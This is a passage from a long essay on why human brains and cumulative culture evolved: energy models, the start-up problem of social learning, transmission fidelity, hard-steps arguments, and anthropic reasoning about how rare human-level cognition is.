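González-Forero and Gardner tried to avoid this problem with a model that calculates brain size from energy costs. Each simulated female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Some of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills that bring in more energy. She may use these skills alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against a rival, or with a partner against another pair. The researchers varied the mix of these four challenges to find which mix produced adults closest to modern women in brain and body weight.

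The best match was 60% solitary challenges against nature, 30% cooperative ones, 10% competition between groups, and almost no competition between individuals. These percentages describe the challenges the simulated females faced, not how much each contributed to brain growth. Cooperation made brains smaller, because a female could rely on her partner's skills instead of spending energy on her own. Competition between individuals either produced large brains on bodies that were too small, or made energy so hard to obtain that growing a brain was no longer worth the energy it took.

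These results contradict the idea that a social arms race enlarged the human brain, but in the model, social skill matters only as a way to obtain energy. An ally who protects a child from violence, for example, adds nothing to fitness. McElreath also warns that some of the model's predictions are sensitive to details such as how skill translates into reproductive success.

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) extended the model to follow evolution over time. In this version, brains grew from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, even though direct selection acted only on the number of ovarian follicles ready to release an egg, which determined fertility. Mutations that put more energy into the brain spread because they were associated with more follicles later in life. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore describe the human brain as a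 "by-product" of selection for fertility.

A larger brain is still useful in González-Forero's model because it supports more skill, which brings in energy that can go into reproduction. Fertility was the only trait under direct selection, because the model assumes that everyone has the same chance of survival. But when González-Forero included indirect effects, selection favoured larger brains at first. The rule about the next gram is compatible with this result because it counts every effect on offspring, direct or indirect. González-Forero says that the work illustrates why human brain size could have evolved but does not establish why it did.

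The result also depended on the starting population. With the mixture of challenges that best fits *Homo sapiens*, human-sized brains evolved from ancestors that could grow large bodies, but another starting population evolved to have no brain. No real primate could survive without a brain, so this outcome shows the limits of the model. It also shows that the same conditions need not lead every lineage to a large brain.

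### Eyes are costly too

An eye also has to provide enough benefit to justify the resources it uses. When animals settle in a dark cave, sight no longer benefits them, and under the formula the best size for an eye falls to zero. The Mexican tetra, a small fish with a sighted surface form and a blind cave form, fits this prediction.

Saving energy may not fully explain why cave animals lose their eyes, though. Mutations that damage an eye do no harm in the dark, so they can accumulate there. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* explains that biologists favoured this neutral explanation until genetic and developmental studies supported a role for selection. Selection to save energy would be strongest where food is scarce, but *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* notes that an experienced observer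 of the tetra's caves doubted that food was scarce there.

Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014), in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, measured a 27% energy saving in cavefish, but it came from losing a daily metabolic cycle rather than losing eyes. Saving energy seems an unlikely reason for eye loss in a group of cave-dwelling electric fish. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* points out that these fish still generate electric fields, which can take up to a quarter of an animal's energy budget.

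Biological demands alone therefore do not distinguish brains from eyes, and they did not stop elephants, whales, parrots and crows from evolving large brains. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) suggests that hominin brain growth may belong to a wider trend toward larger brains in many animals. One could still argue that these demands kept other lineages from evolving a brain quite like ours, since none of these animals is known to have one. An elephant's cortex, for instance, has far fewer neurons. But we would still need to explain why the benefits of such a cortex outweighed its demands in our lineage and not in theirs.

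In González-Forero and Gardner's model, human-sized brains evolved only when learning had weakly diminishing returns, so that a young female kept getting better at obtaining energy as she gained skills. An animal that has to discover every skill for itself may soon run out of skills worth the effort, while one that can learn from others has many more available. The model does not include culture, so this link between social learning and brain size is speculative, but it would explain why a large brain could bring in enough energy to support itself in a group that already knows a great deal, but not in a solitary learner.

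## Why cumulative culture is hard to start

An individual with a large brain can learn a lot from a group that already knows a lot, but the group has to build up that knowledge first. Cumulative culture is socially learned knowledge that improves over generations beyond what one individual could invent. *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) describes the !Kung San of the Kalahari, who need to know which plants are edible, how to find them in different seasons, how to track game and how to make arrow poison. The Inuit have the same kind of brain but use very different skills to live on the Arctic tundra.

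Social learning by itself is common. Boyd and Richerson cite a review that lists 97 examples from foraging alone, in animals including baboons, sparrows, lizards and fish. But an animal could work out nearly all of these habits on its own. A young rat, for instance, comes to prefer a food after smelling it on another rat's fur. The preference can spread through a population, but a solitary rat could learn to eat the same food. The only exceptions Boyd and Richerson accept are birdsong dialects, human culture and perhaps some chimpanzee behaviour.

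### Copying needs something worth copying

Boyd and Richerson trace the difference to how animals learn from each other. Suppose an early hominin discovers how to strike sharp flakes from a stone. Her companions spend time near her and near the right stones, so some of them discover it too. Biologists call this local enhancement. It can keep the habit going, but if she later finds a better way to strike, that improvement is lost when she dies, because the others each have to discover flaking for themselves. In observational learning, a youngster watches her make the better flake and begins from there, so improvements can add up.

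Intelligence and group living do not seem to be enough to produce observational learning. Capuchin monkeys use tools in the wild and live in groups, yet Boyd and Richerson cite laboratory evidence that the monkeys do not learn by observing others. If observational learning requires special mental mechanisms, these probably have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits unless there are skills worth copying.

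A simplified version of the argument needs three quantities. Let *q* be the chance of finding a model who has a complex skill, *v* the fitness gain from having the skill, and *c* the fitness cost of the ability to copy it. The ability pays when

*qv* > *c*

With *v* = 0.10 and *c* = 0.01, copiers gain only when *q* exceeds 0.1, and at *q* = 0.5 their advantage is 4%. But the first copier lives in a population where nobody has the skill, because it takes generations of copying to develop. *q* is therefore close to 0, and she leaves about 1% fewer offspring than her neighbours. Selection tends to remove the ability to copy before the skills that would make it useful can develop. Boyd and Richerson call this an "adaptive valley". It resembles the fitness valleys described earlier, except that its depth depends on what the rest of the population knows.

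Their own model is less stark, because it gives every individual some chance of discovering the skill alone. It also allows for changes in the environment that make an old skill useless. Suppose that 5% of individuals discover the skill, that the environment changes once in 100 generations on average, that the skill raises fitness by 10%, and that copying takes as much effort as discovery. A rare copier who observes one random member of the previous generation then gains

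0.05 × 0.99 × 0.10 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0047

or about 0.5%. The 0.05 is the chance that her model has the skill, the 0.99 is the chance that it still works, and the 0.95 is the chance that she would not have discovered it anyway. Once copiers are common, the skill builds up among them and the gain rises to about 7.9%. If the ability costs 1%, it cannot spread while it is rare, although it would easily persist once it was common.

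In another of their models, a technique can improve without any single discovery. Suppose each individual can close 10% of the gap between its starting technique and the best possible one. Without copying, every generation makes the same 10% improvement and then loses it. If individuals copied perfectly and the environment stayed the same, they would close 65% of the gap in 10 generations and 88% in 20. But the first copier can copy only the 10% improvement that her elders made on their own.

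### Rogers' paradox

Copying spreads easily when it saves effort, but it may then do nothing for the species as a whole. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined an animal that can either learn for itself which of two behaviours suits its environment or copy a random member of the previous generation. Suppose the right behaviour raises fitness by 10%, learning it uses up half of this gain, copying uses up none of it, and the environment has a 10% chance of changing in each generation. Animals that learn for themselves always gain 5%. The first copier gains 9% on average, because the animal it copies has learned for itself and the information is usually still correct.

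As copiers become more common, more of them copy other copiers, and their information gets older. In this example, the copiers' advantage disappears when they make up 89% of the population. A copier then gains 5% on average, the same as an animal that learns for itself, so the population is no better off than before copying evolved. This result is known as Rogers' paradox.

Rogers accepted that culture helps humans and asked which feature missing from his model explains why. He listed four candidates: individuals may copy those who are doing well, prefer behaviour that works, improve on what they copy, or choose when to copy and when to learn alone. According to *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, culture raises average fitness only if it makes individual learning more accurate or reduces the fitness lost by doing it. One way to do this is "critical social learning", in which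 an animal copies first and learns for itself only if the result is unsatisfactory. If every animal in the example did this, and checking did not reduce fitness, copied behaviour would be wrong only 5% of the time and the average gain would rise from 5% to almost 10%.

The first copier does well in Rogers' model but badly in Boyd and Richerson's because it copies different things in each. An animal can benefit immediately from copying what its neighbours have learned alone, which helps explain why social learning is so common. Skills that nobody can learn alone would raise the fitness of the whole population, but the first copier has nobody to copy them from.

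### How accurately a skill passes on

Even an established skill lasts only if learners copy it well enough. Transmission fidelity, *p*, is the probability that a learner copies a skill correctly. If each skilled person has one learner, the skill reaches 1/(1 − *p*) people on average, counting its inventor, before a learner fails to copy it. That is 10 people at a fidelity of 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Raising fidelity from 90% to 95% therefore doubles the number of people who might improve the skill before it disappears.

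When each skilled person has more than one learner, there is also a threshold of copying fidelity below which a skill dies out. With two learners per skilled person and a fidelity of 45%, an average of 0.9 learners succeed, so the skill eventually disappears. At 55%, an average of 1.1 succeed, and the skill can spread. A slight improvement in copying can therefore determine whether a population keeps a skill. This point has also been used in arguments about how suddenly AI might improve.

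Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated how losing skills affects the growth of a culture. Each simulated group began with two simple skills and went through 5,000 events. An event could add a new simple skill, combine two existing skills, modify one or lose one. When losses made up more than half of the events, no cumulative culture developed. At 50% it developed to a limited extent, and at 40% the number and complexity of skills rose sharply. Considered separately, the loss rate accounted for 75% of the variation in how cumulative the cultures became, and the combination rate accounted for 30%. The rate at which groups added new simple skills did not make a significant difference.

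A threshold at one half is partly built into this design, since a culture that loses skills more often than it gains them must shrink. Lewis and Laland also let the four rates vary independently, and the loss rate still mattered most. But they used the loss rate as a stand-in for fidelity, and they noted that no data existed on typical fidelity in different species. Their work shows how a modest change in copying could have started cumulative culture, but it provides no evidence that such a change took place.

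Some skills can also improve without specialised, high-fidelity learning. In an experiment described in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, tools improved from one maker to the next without it. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, explains that learners can often infer how to make a simple object, such as a pot, from the finished product, whereas arrow poison offers far fewer clues. Derex adds that population size matters too, because a larger group has more people to learn from and is less likely to lose a skill by accident. People in Tasmania lost complex tools, possibly because changes in their population disrupted how they passed on skills.

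### Ways past the start

In Boyd and Richerson's model, copiers learn from random members of the previous generation, but many young animals spend most of their time with a parent. A youngster with a rare gene for copying usually inherited it from a parent who also copies, so she may grow up beside another copier even if only one animal in a thousand is one. Her family could then build up skills that its neighbours lack. Selection can also favour teaching within the family, because the benefits go to relatives. But a single family can easily lose a skill. If there is one learner per generation, with a 90% chance of learning the skill, it lasts only 10 generations on average, and an early death can end it sooner.

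Copying could also begin with simple skills. If half the population can discover a skill alone, instead of 5%, the rare copier in the earlier example gains about 2.5%, which outweighs a loss of 1%. Her descendants can then use the same ability on harder skills. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) likewise found that accurate copying evolves more robustly when traits are simple and problems are easy. Accurate copying also requires individual learning to be infrequent and to reduce fitness, and the paper suggests that these strict conditions may explain why social learning is common and cumulative culture is rare.

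Boyd and Richerson suggest that observational learning began as a side effect of other adaptations. To copy usefully, an animal may need to understand what another animal is trying to do, and that understanding could have evolved because it helped individuals predict how their companions would behave. Larger brains that evolved because they helped animals find food might also have made copying easier to evolve. But more brainpower does not always strengthen selection for copying. In the simulations in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, selection for social learners was strongest at intermediate mental capacity.

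None of these routes was open only to hominins. Chimpanzees also live with relatives and have simple skills to copy, and several other lineages have large brains. The start-up problem is a reason to expect cumulative culture to be rare, but it doesn't explain why hominins in particular overcame it.

### Language needs a listener

Language is hard to start because a new signal and the ability to understand it are each useless without the other. Boyd and Richerson describe earlier models in which one gene affects the sender's behaviour and another affects the receiver's, so communication evolves only if both change. If each change were present in 1% of a population, a speaker using the new signal would meet somebody who could understand her in only about one encounter in 100.

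Relatives could help here too, since they are more likely to share new genes. They also have less reason to mislead each other, and listeners do better to ignore signals that are often false. Signaling and interpreting need not begin together, because if animals already draw conclusions from one another's cries, the first individual to make a slightly more informative cry has listeners. Merge would not have needed a listener if it first served private thought, as Berwick and Chomsky think.

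Even a crude language would have made other skills easier to pass on, because a teacher could point out which part of an action mattered. Language could then have helped cumulative culture past its threshold, and a growing stock of skills would have given people more to talk about.

### What other animals can copy

In *Identification of the social and cognitive processes underlying human cumulative culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave a puzzle box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchins and children aged three and four to compare how well the members of each group learned from each other. The box had three stages, each with a better reward than the last. Children often reached the higher stages, but chimpanzees and capuchins rarely did. Only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the final stage after 30 hours, according to Felix's *Cumulative culture makes us different* (2012), a student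 newspaper article. The children taught each other with words, imitated each other and helped each other. Those who experienced more of this did better. The team saw none of these behaviours in the other species.

The original experiment did not test children working alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues did so in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020) and found that children could reach the final stage without any social help. The results with the box therefore show a difference between species, but not that children learned something they could never have invented. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner also doubted that the results proved that chimpanzees have no cumulative culture at all.

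Some researchers hold that apes never copy know-how. They think each ape reinvents behaviour that was already within its reach, and its companions only draw its attention to the right place or object. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues tested this on 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia (*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, 2024). To get food from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None of the chimpanzees managed it during three months with the box and plenty of balls.

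The researchers then trained one female in each group. Another 14 chimpanzees learned the skill, each after watching a successful chimpanzee at least nine times. Statistical analysis supported social learning over independent discovery. But the skill was hard to learn, and one chimpanzee watched 406 successful attempts without learning it.

Bumblebees, whose brains are tiny, did something similar. For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red tab to reach sugar water. Two colonies had access to closed boxes for 12 days and a third for 24, and no bee opened one. Even the demonstrators would not push the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it. Yet five of 15 untrained bees learned both steps from a demonstrator, without a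 reward for the first.

Both experiments weaken the claim that only humans can learn what they would not have invented, although three months or 24 days of failure cannot prove that an animal would never find the solution. They also suggest why such learning does not start cumulative culture in the wild. The researchers supplied the invention by training demonstrators, which raised *q* above zero. Without those demonstrators, the bees and chimpanzees would have had nobody to copy the skill from, even though they were able to copy it.

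### Why human culture keeps going

If other animals can copy complex skills, human culture may be distinctive for another reason. *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (Morgan and Feldman, 2024) argues that neither accumulation nor accurate transmission is unique to humans. For example, humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex over time, and chimpanzee tool use goes back thousands of years or more (ASU News, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024). Morgan and Feldman also compared human culture with non-genetic biological inheritance, such as epigenetic changes, which affect how genes work without altering their sequence. In a release republished by SciTechDaily, Morgan says that these systems also accumulate changes but eventually reach limits and stop.

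Human culture has met no such limit so far. The Conversation contrasts animal cultures, which affect a few activities such as courtship and feeding, with human ones, which extend to clothing, table manners, storytelling and a growing list of other things. This open-endedness is close to what defines human-level cognition, so the contrast describes the difference more precisely but doesn't explain it. Derex suggests that open-ended culture may depend on more demanding abilities, such as setting new goals, building ideas from parts and reasoning by analogy.

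Lewis and Laland's simulations provide some support for this. They compared two kinds of culture that lost skills at the same rate (40% of events). The number of skills levelled off where invention from scratch was relatively common, but grew faster and faster where people more often combined and modified existing skills. The shape of these curves depends on an assumption that events happen more often as skills accumulate, but the contrast suggests that accurate transmission alone does not make a culture open-ended.

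### Culture or intelligence

According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans outperform other apes mainly because they are better at learning from others, and only indirectly because they reason better. In tests by Herrmann and colleagues, children outdid chimpanzees only on the social tasks, which fits this hypothesis. The range of places where hunter-gatherers live also fits it, since even a very intelligent newcomer to the Arctic would probably die without someone to explain how to survive there.

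One reason to think that cumulative culture depends on intelligence is that copying creates nothing new. Somebody has to invent techniques, recognise which ones are worth keeping and adapt them to new purposes. *Beyond social learning* (2021) argues that cumulative culture depends as critically on cognitive flexibility as on accurate transmission. If chimpanzees and even bees can copy skills they did not invent, an inability to copy is less likely to be what keeps other species from developing cumulative culture. The fossil record also seems to favour intelligence, because brains grew while handaxes barely changed. But stone tools preserve only a small part of what people knew, and knowledge of plants or animal tracks could have accumulated without leaving any physical evidence.

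Technology can also improve without much understanding. Derex describes evidence that people who copy the most successful individuals can refine a tool over generations without knowing why it works, but he regards the importance of causal reasoning as an open question. A complex artefact is also poor evidence of an intelligent maker. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich observe in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those made by animals with limited cognitive abilities and no cultural learning.

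The two explanations overlap, because a more intelligent learner may copy better and a richer culture gives an intelligent learner more knowledge to use. Evidence could still help separate them. If chimpanzees copied as accurately as people do, poor copying could not explain their lack of cumulative culture. Researchers could also follow children and young apes for years and test them on physical problems unlike anything the children had been taught. If the children's lead were as large on these problems as on familiar ones, that would favour the intelligence explanation, though no one can ethically raise a child without culture for comparison.

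Biologists have already bred fish for larger brains and flies for better learning. They could breed one line of animals for accurate copying and another for solving problems alone, then see whether skills accumulate in either. For our own lineage, the most useful evidence would be the date of the first techniques too elaborate for one person to reinvent. Culture could have driven the fastest growth of the brain only if those techniques came first.

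## What a single origin can tell us about difficulty

The start-up problem is a reason to expect human-level cognition to be rare, but it gives no estimate of how rare. One way to estimate this is to count origins, as biologists do for eyes. The count for human-level cognition is one, but we could not have observed a count of zero. Only a species with something like human-level cognition can ask how often it evolves, so everyone who asks lives on a planet where it evolved at least once. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only outcomes that produce observers can be observed.

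Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) describes two extreme cases. In one, human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. In the other, each planet with life has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of developing it. In either case, every civilisation would find that evolution had produced its ancestors, so our own existence doesn't seem to help us tell which case is ours.

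### One origin among a hundred lineages

The number of origins is slightly more informative. If a planet has 100 lineages that might evolve human-level cognition, and every lineage has the same independent chance, *p*, then the chance of exactly one origin is 100*p*(1 − *p*)^99, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^100. Across many such planets, the first expression divided by the second gives the share of planets with observers where human-level cognition evolved exactly once.

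| Chance for each lineage | Exactly one origin, among all planets | Exactly one origin, among planets with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 99.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 99.995% |

If 100 lineages each had a 1 in 10 chance of evolving human-level cognition, a planet would average ten origins and would almost never have just one. Our single origin is therefore strong evidence that the chance is lower than 1 in 10, but it tells us little about how much lower. Among planets where human-level cognition evolves at least once, a single origin is only 1.7 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 10,000 as if it is 1 in 100, and about equally likely if the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

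The middle column shows how much the selection effect matters. We did not pick Earth at random. If we had picked a planet at random and found exactly one origin there, that would favor a probability of 1 in 100 over 1 in 10,000 by about 37 to 1.

Real lineages are neither equal nor independent, and the number 100 is arbitrary. The calculation also assumes that one success doesn't change the other lineages' chances. If the first success always blocked the rest, every planet with observers would have exactly one origin, so even a 1 in 10 chance per lineage would fit what we see.

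### Hard steps and the age of the Earth

The date of our arrival is another clue to how difficult human-level cognition was to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared the time intelligent observers took to evolve on Earth, nearly 5 billion years, with the time available, which he took to be the Sun's stable lifetime of about 10 billion years. He also considered how long evolution would take on average without a time limit. That average depends on biology and the Sun's lifetime depends on physics, so there is no obvious reason for them to be similar.

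If the average time observers take to evolve were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter thought the two were unlikely to be about equal by coincidence. He therefore concluded that the average is much longer than the Sun's lifetime, so most planets like Earth never produce observers. The few that do must produce them before their star fails, and will often do so late in the star's life.

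On this account, the delay comes from hard steps, which are changes that are necessary for humans to evolve but unlikely to happen in the time a planet stays habitable. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) quotes two that Carter proposed: the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

The chance that one such step has happened by time *t* grows roughly in proportion to *t*. If *n* hard steps must happen in order, the chance that all of them have happened grows as *t* to the power *n*. Among planets that complete every step within their habitable period *T*, the share that have finished by time *t* is therefore

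(*t*/*T*)^*n*

Later research shortened the estimate of Earth's habitable future to about 1.1 billion years, which makes *t* about 4.5 billion years and *T* about 5.6 billion. On these figures, 80% of successful planets would have finished by time *t* if there were one hard step, 42% with four, 22% with seven and only about 1% with twenty. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* puts the likely number of hard steps between 0 and 7.

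This kind of evidence limits how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson explained why with a puzzle about picking locks. Somebody has one hour to open five locks in a row by trial and error, and we hear only about the successes. Three of the locks would take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the successful attempts, these three take about equally long, because an attempt fails if any of them takes its usual time. Shulman and Bostrom add that a lock with an average time of a million years would also take about as long in a successful attempt.

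The model also implies that hard steps should rarely bunch together. If there were five and the last has only just happened, the other four should be scattered at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them fell within the 6 million years since our split from chimpanzees is about 4 × 6 ÷ 4,500, or 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer that the human line has passed at most one hard step since the split, though that step could still have been extremely unlikely.

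Mills and colleagues reject a premise of Carter's argument, that observers would not arrive long after evolution was otherwise ready to produce them. Carter could think of no reason for such a delay, but geologists can think of several, of which low oxygen is the best known. Earth's air had almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and the level settled near today's only about 400 million years ago. Judging from the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53–59% of the present level. An open fire needs about 88%. The atmosphere has therefore been reliably suitable for humans for only about the last 9% of Earth's history. On this view, we arrived late because the planet took a long time to become habitable for animals like us, and there may have been no hard steps.

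Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter. They concede that the five most popular candidates for hard steps are spaced fairly evenly, as Carter's model predicts. These candidates are the origins of life, of oxygen-producing photosynthesis, of complex cells, of animals and of *Homo sapiens*. Their explanation also requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely. If it was a fluke, it was itself a hard step, though a geological one. They propose looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of distant planets. If they are right, it should be common on old, Earth-like ones.

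Such observations would be far more relevant to the early steps than to the last one. Low oxygen can explain why nothing like a human lived a billion years ago, but it doesn't explain why, as far as anyone knows, no such species existed during the about 400 million years before humans when the air was suitable.

### Improbable, pre-empted or lost

An evolutionary singularity is a trait known to have evolved only once. Mills and colleagues give three possible explanations for a singularity. The trait may be improbable. It may be fairly probable, but the first lineage to evolve it prevented others from doing so. Or it may have evolved repeatedly, and the evidence of the other origins has disappeared.

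Vermeij (2006), in *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, tested whether some innovations seem unique only because evidence that they evolved repeatedly has been lost. He compared 23 innovations that biologists traditionally regarded as unique, including the genetic code, feathers and human language, with 55 that arose more than once. Live Science reports that most of the supposedly unique ones are more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones are much younger. We would expect this pattern if time erases evidence of repetition.

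Vermeij also looked at how large groups of species usually become after evolving a repeated innovation, such as the labral tooth, a projection that some predatory sea snails use to attack prey. Between 50% and 75% of the groups with a fossil record contained five species or fewer. Groups that small can easily die out and leave no trace. If two closely related lineages made the same innovation long ago, later mutations may also have overwritten the genetic differences that would have distinguished them.

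An amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how we could mistake a repeated origin for a single one. The ancestors of plants and algae became able to photosynthesise by taking in bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. *Paulinella* did much the same with different bacteria only 90 to 140 million years ago. It has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned of this second origin.

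The age pattern has other possible explanations. Ancient innovations have had longer to spread and shut out rivals, and some may have evolved only once because they were hard to evolve. Vermeij's comparison shows that when a trait is very old, a single known origin is weak evidence that it arose only once. Human language is young and is the exception to his pattern. Vermeij nevertheless thinks language is such a good idea that it would evolve again, according to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, but his test gives that opinion little support.

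Human-level cognition could also have evolved in other species whose traces have been lost. Mills and colleagues cite an argument that geologists might struggle to recognise an industrial civilisation from hundreds of millions of years ago. A species with our capacity but little technology would be even easier to miss, and our own species spent most of its 300,000 years without farming. But no fossil suggests such a species outside the human line. Neanderthals might count as a second origin within that line, but they were so closely related to us that they would tell us little about the chances of other animals.

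### When the first lineage keeps the others out

The best worked-out example of a mechanism for pre-emption comes from microbes. In *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026) asked why the ability to live on light energy is known to have arisen only twice, although it first appeared at least 3.5 billion years ago. One system uses chlorophyll in large clusters of proteins, and the other uses retinal, a pigment attached to a single small protein.

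Burnetti and colleagues modelled how much energy each system yields for the light it receives and for the protein a cell must build. Chlorophyll did better on both measures in dim light, and retinal did better in bright light. The crossover came at about 186 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, close to the level at which retinal becomes unusually common in the ocean. Between them, the two systems leave little room for another. A newly evolved system would start out inefficient and have to compete with systems that evolution had already refined.

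The result shows how an innovation can be rare without being difficult. It does not show that other systems began to evolve and failed, because a model of competition cannot be used to count failures. It also shows that pre-emption has limits, since both systems survived because each works best under different conditions.

Humans could certainly stop another species from evolving human-level cognition today. Shulman and Bostrom note that our technology has caused mass extinctions and that we occupy the niche of the dominant tool user. If most human-level species block rivals in this way, most civilisations will find no equals on their own planet, however easily such species evolve. But humans cannot have blocked other species before humans existed, so if human-level cognition were easy to evolve, another lineage should have evolved it first. Lineweaver asks who occupied the supposed intelligence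 niche 500 million, 1 billion or 2 billion years ago, and suggests algae and jellyfish as absurd candidates.

To put numbers on this objection, suppose that all the lineages on Earth together would produce a human-level species once every *m* million years on average, at a steady rate. The chance that none appears in 400 million years is then e^(−400/*m*), which is about 2% if *m* is 100, 37% if *m* is 400, and 82% if *m* is 2,000. So a niche that stays empty for 400 million years is good evidence that the trait arises less often than once every 100 million years, but it doesn't let us distinguish a moderately rare trait from an extremely rare one.

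A selection effect also applies here. If another species had filled the niche 300 million years ago, we might not be here to notice. But that species would then be asking the question, and it would find that the niche had been empty for a much shorter time. If human-level cognition evolved quickly wherever it could, most civilisations would have arisen after a similarly short wait, unlike ours.

The weakest assumption is that the rate is steady. For most of those 400 million years, there may have been no animals with brains large enough to be a realistic starting point. According to Lineweaver, dolphins reached their present relative brain size about 20 million years ago. If the opportunity has lasted only that long, the chance of an empty niche with *m* at 100 is 82%. Pre-emption is then hardly needed to explain why a second human-level species has not already evolved, though it could still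 explain why none will in the future.

### Is human-like intelligence convergent?

Mayr and Sagan disagreed partly about whether other lineages were heading in the same direction as ours. Sagan claimed that it is better to be smart, and Mayr replied that bacteria, fungi and plants never became so. Among more than 28 animal phyla, he counted intelligence in one, the phylum that includes vertebrates, and, with some doubt, in octopuses and their relatives. Within the vertebrates' phylum, he attributed high intelligence only to a small subdivision of the primates.

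Sagan objected that single-celled organisms did evolve intelligence, because we descend from them. Lineweaver thinks this misses Mayr's point, which was about the lineages that stayed single-celled after splitting from ours. Bacteria, for example, have had about 3 billion years since the split without evolving intelligence.

The astronomer Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for extraterrestrial intelligence in 1960, told Lineweaver that the fossil record shows brains growing steadily in all kinds of animals, even through mass extinctions. Lineweaver reexamined a graph of relative brain size over the last 200 million years. The human line rises steeply, as the elephant line would on a graph of nose length, but most other lines stayed flat after splitting from it. The exceptions were dolphins, birds, and a group containing hoofed mammals and carnivores. He pointed out that dolphins,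 despite their large brains, have never built a radio telescope. Because they have no hands and live in water, their example shows that a large brain is not enough, but not that the remaining steps are improbable for every animal.

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris takes the opposite view. In *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* (2003), he documented many cases of convergence. Sabre-toothed predators evolved among both marsupial and placental mammals, and flight evolved in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. If evolution so often produces the same solutions, it may tend to produce human-like intelligence too. Humans could be both "inevitable" and "lonely", as his title suggests, if they are a likely outcome wherever life flourishes but few planets suit life.

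Lineweaver replies, as he does about eyes, that these lineages were not independent enough. The last common ancestor of dolphins and humans, about 85 million years ago, already had a head, a small brain and a long-established set of genes for modifying both. Thousands of descendant species varied these same features, so some were bound to end up with larger brains. Genetic research supports part of this reply. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* describes a finding by Conte and colleagues that the longer lineages have been apart, the less likely they are to evolve the same adaptation by the same genetic means.

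Shared ancestry is a good reason not to extrapolate from dolphins to life on other planets, Lineweaver's main concern. But on Earth, if many mammals inherited the same means of enlarging a brain, more of them should have been able to evolve human-level cognition, which makes it harder to explain why only humans did.

Lineweaver also argues that if human-like intelligence were so useful, we would see many examples of it. That inference confuses how well a trait spreads once it exists with how often it arises. Conway Morris's cases show that evolution repeats many designs, but however often wings or sabre teeth evolved, they cannot show that evolution would repeat a human mind. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* treats convergence as a dominant process, but also recognises a few "Black Swan" innovations that happened only once and transformed the biosphere.

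The evidence favours Lineweaver and Mayr's narrow claim that there is no general trend toward human-like intelligence. It gives less support to the stronger claim that such intelligence could never evolve again.

### Two rules for reasoning about our own existence

How much we should conclude from our own existence depends on a disputed philosophical question. Shulman and Bostrom took it up because some people cite human evolution as evidence that AI is feasible, and they compare two rules.

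The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the principle that observers should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in a group called the reference class. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the further principle that, other things being equal, an observer's own existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

A thought experiment called God's Coin Toss illustrates the difference. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this and learn that your room is one of the first ten.

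Under SSA, heads and tails start out equally likely. With heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but with tails only 1% of people are, so being in one of those rooms favours heads by 100 to 1. If you also use SIA, you start out favouring tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The two factors cancel exactly, so you end up thinking heads and tails equally likely.

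The hundred lineages show the same difference. Shulman applies SSA by treating Earth as a random pick from the planets with civilisations, so the right-hand column of the table applies. A single origin then favours a chance of 1 in 10,000 per lineage over 1 in 100 by 1.7 to 1. Under SIA, the number of planets with observers in our position also matters, so the middle column applies, and 1 in 100 is favoured over 1 in 10,000 by about 37 to 1. SIA does not favour the easiest case, a 1 in 10 chance, because hardly any planet would then have a single origin like ours.

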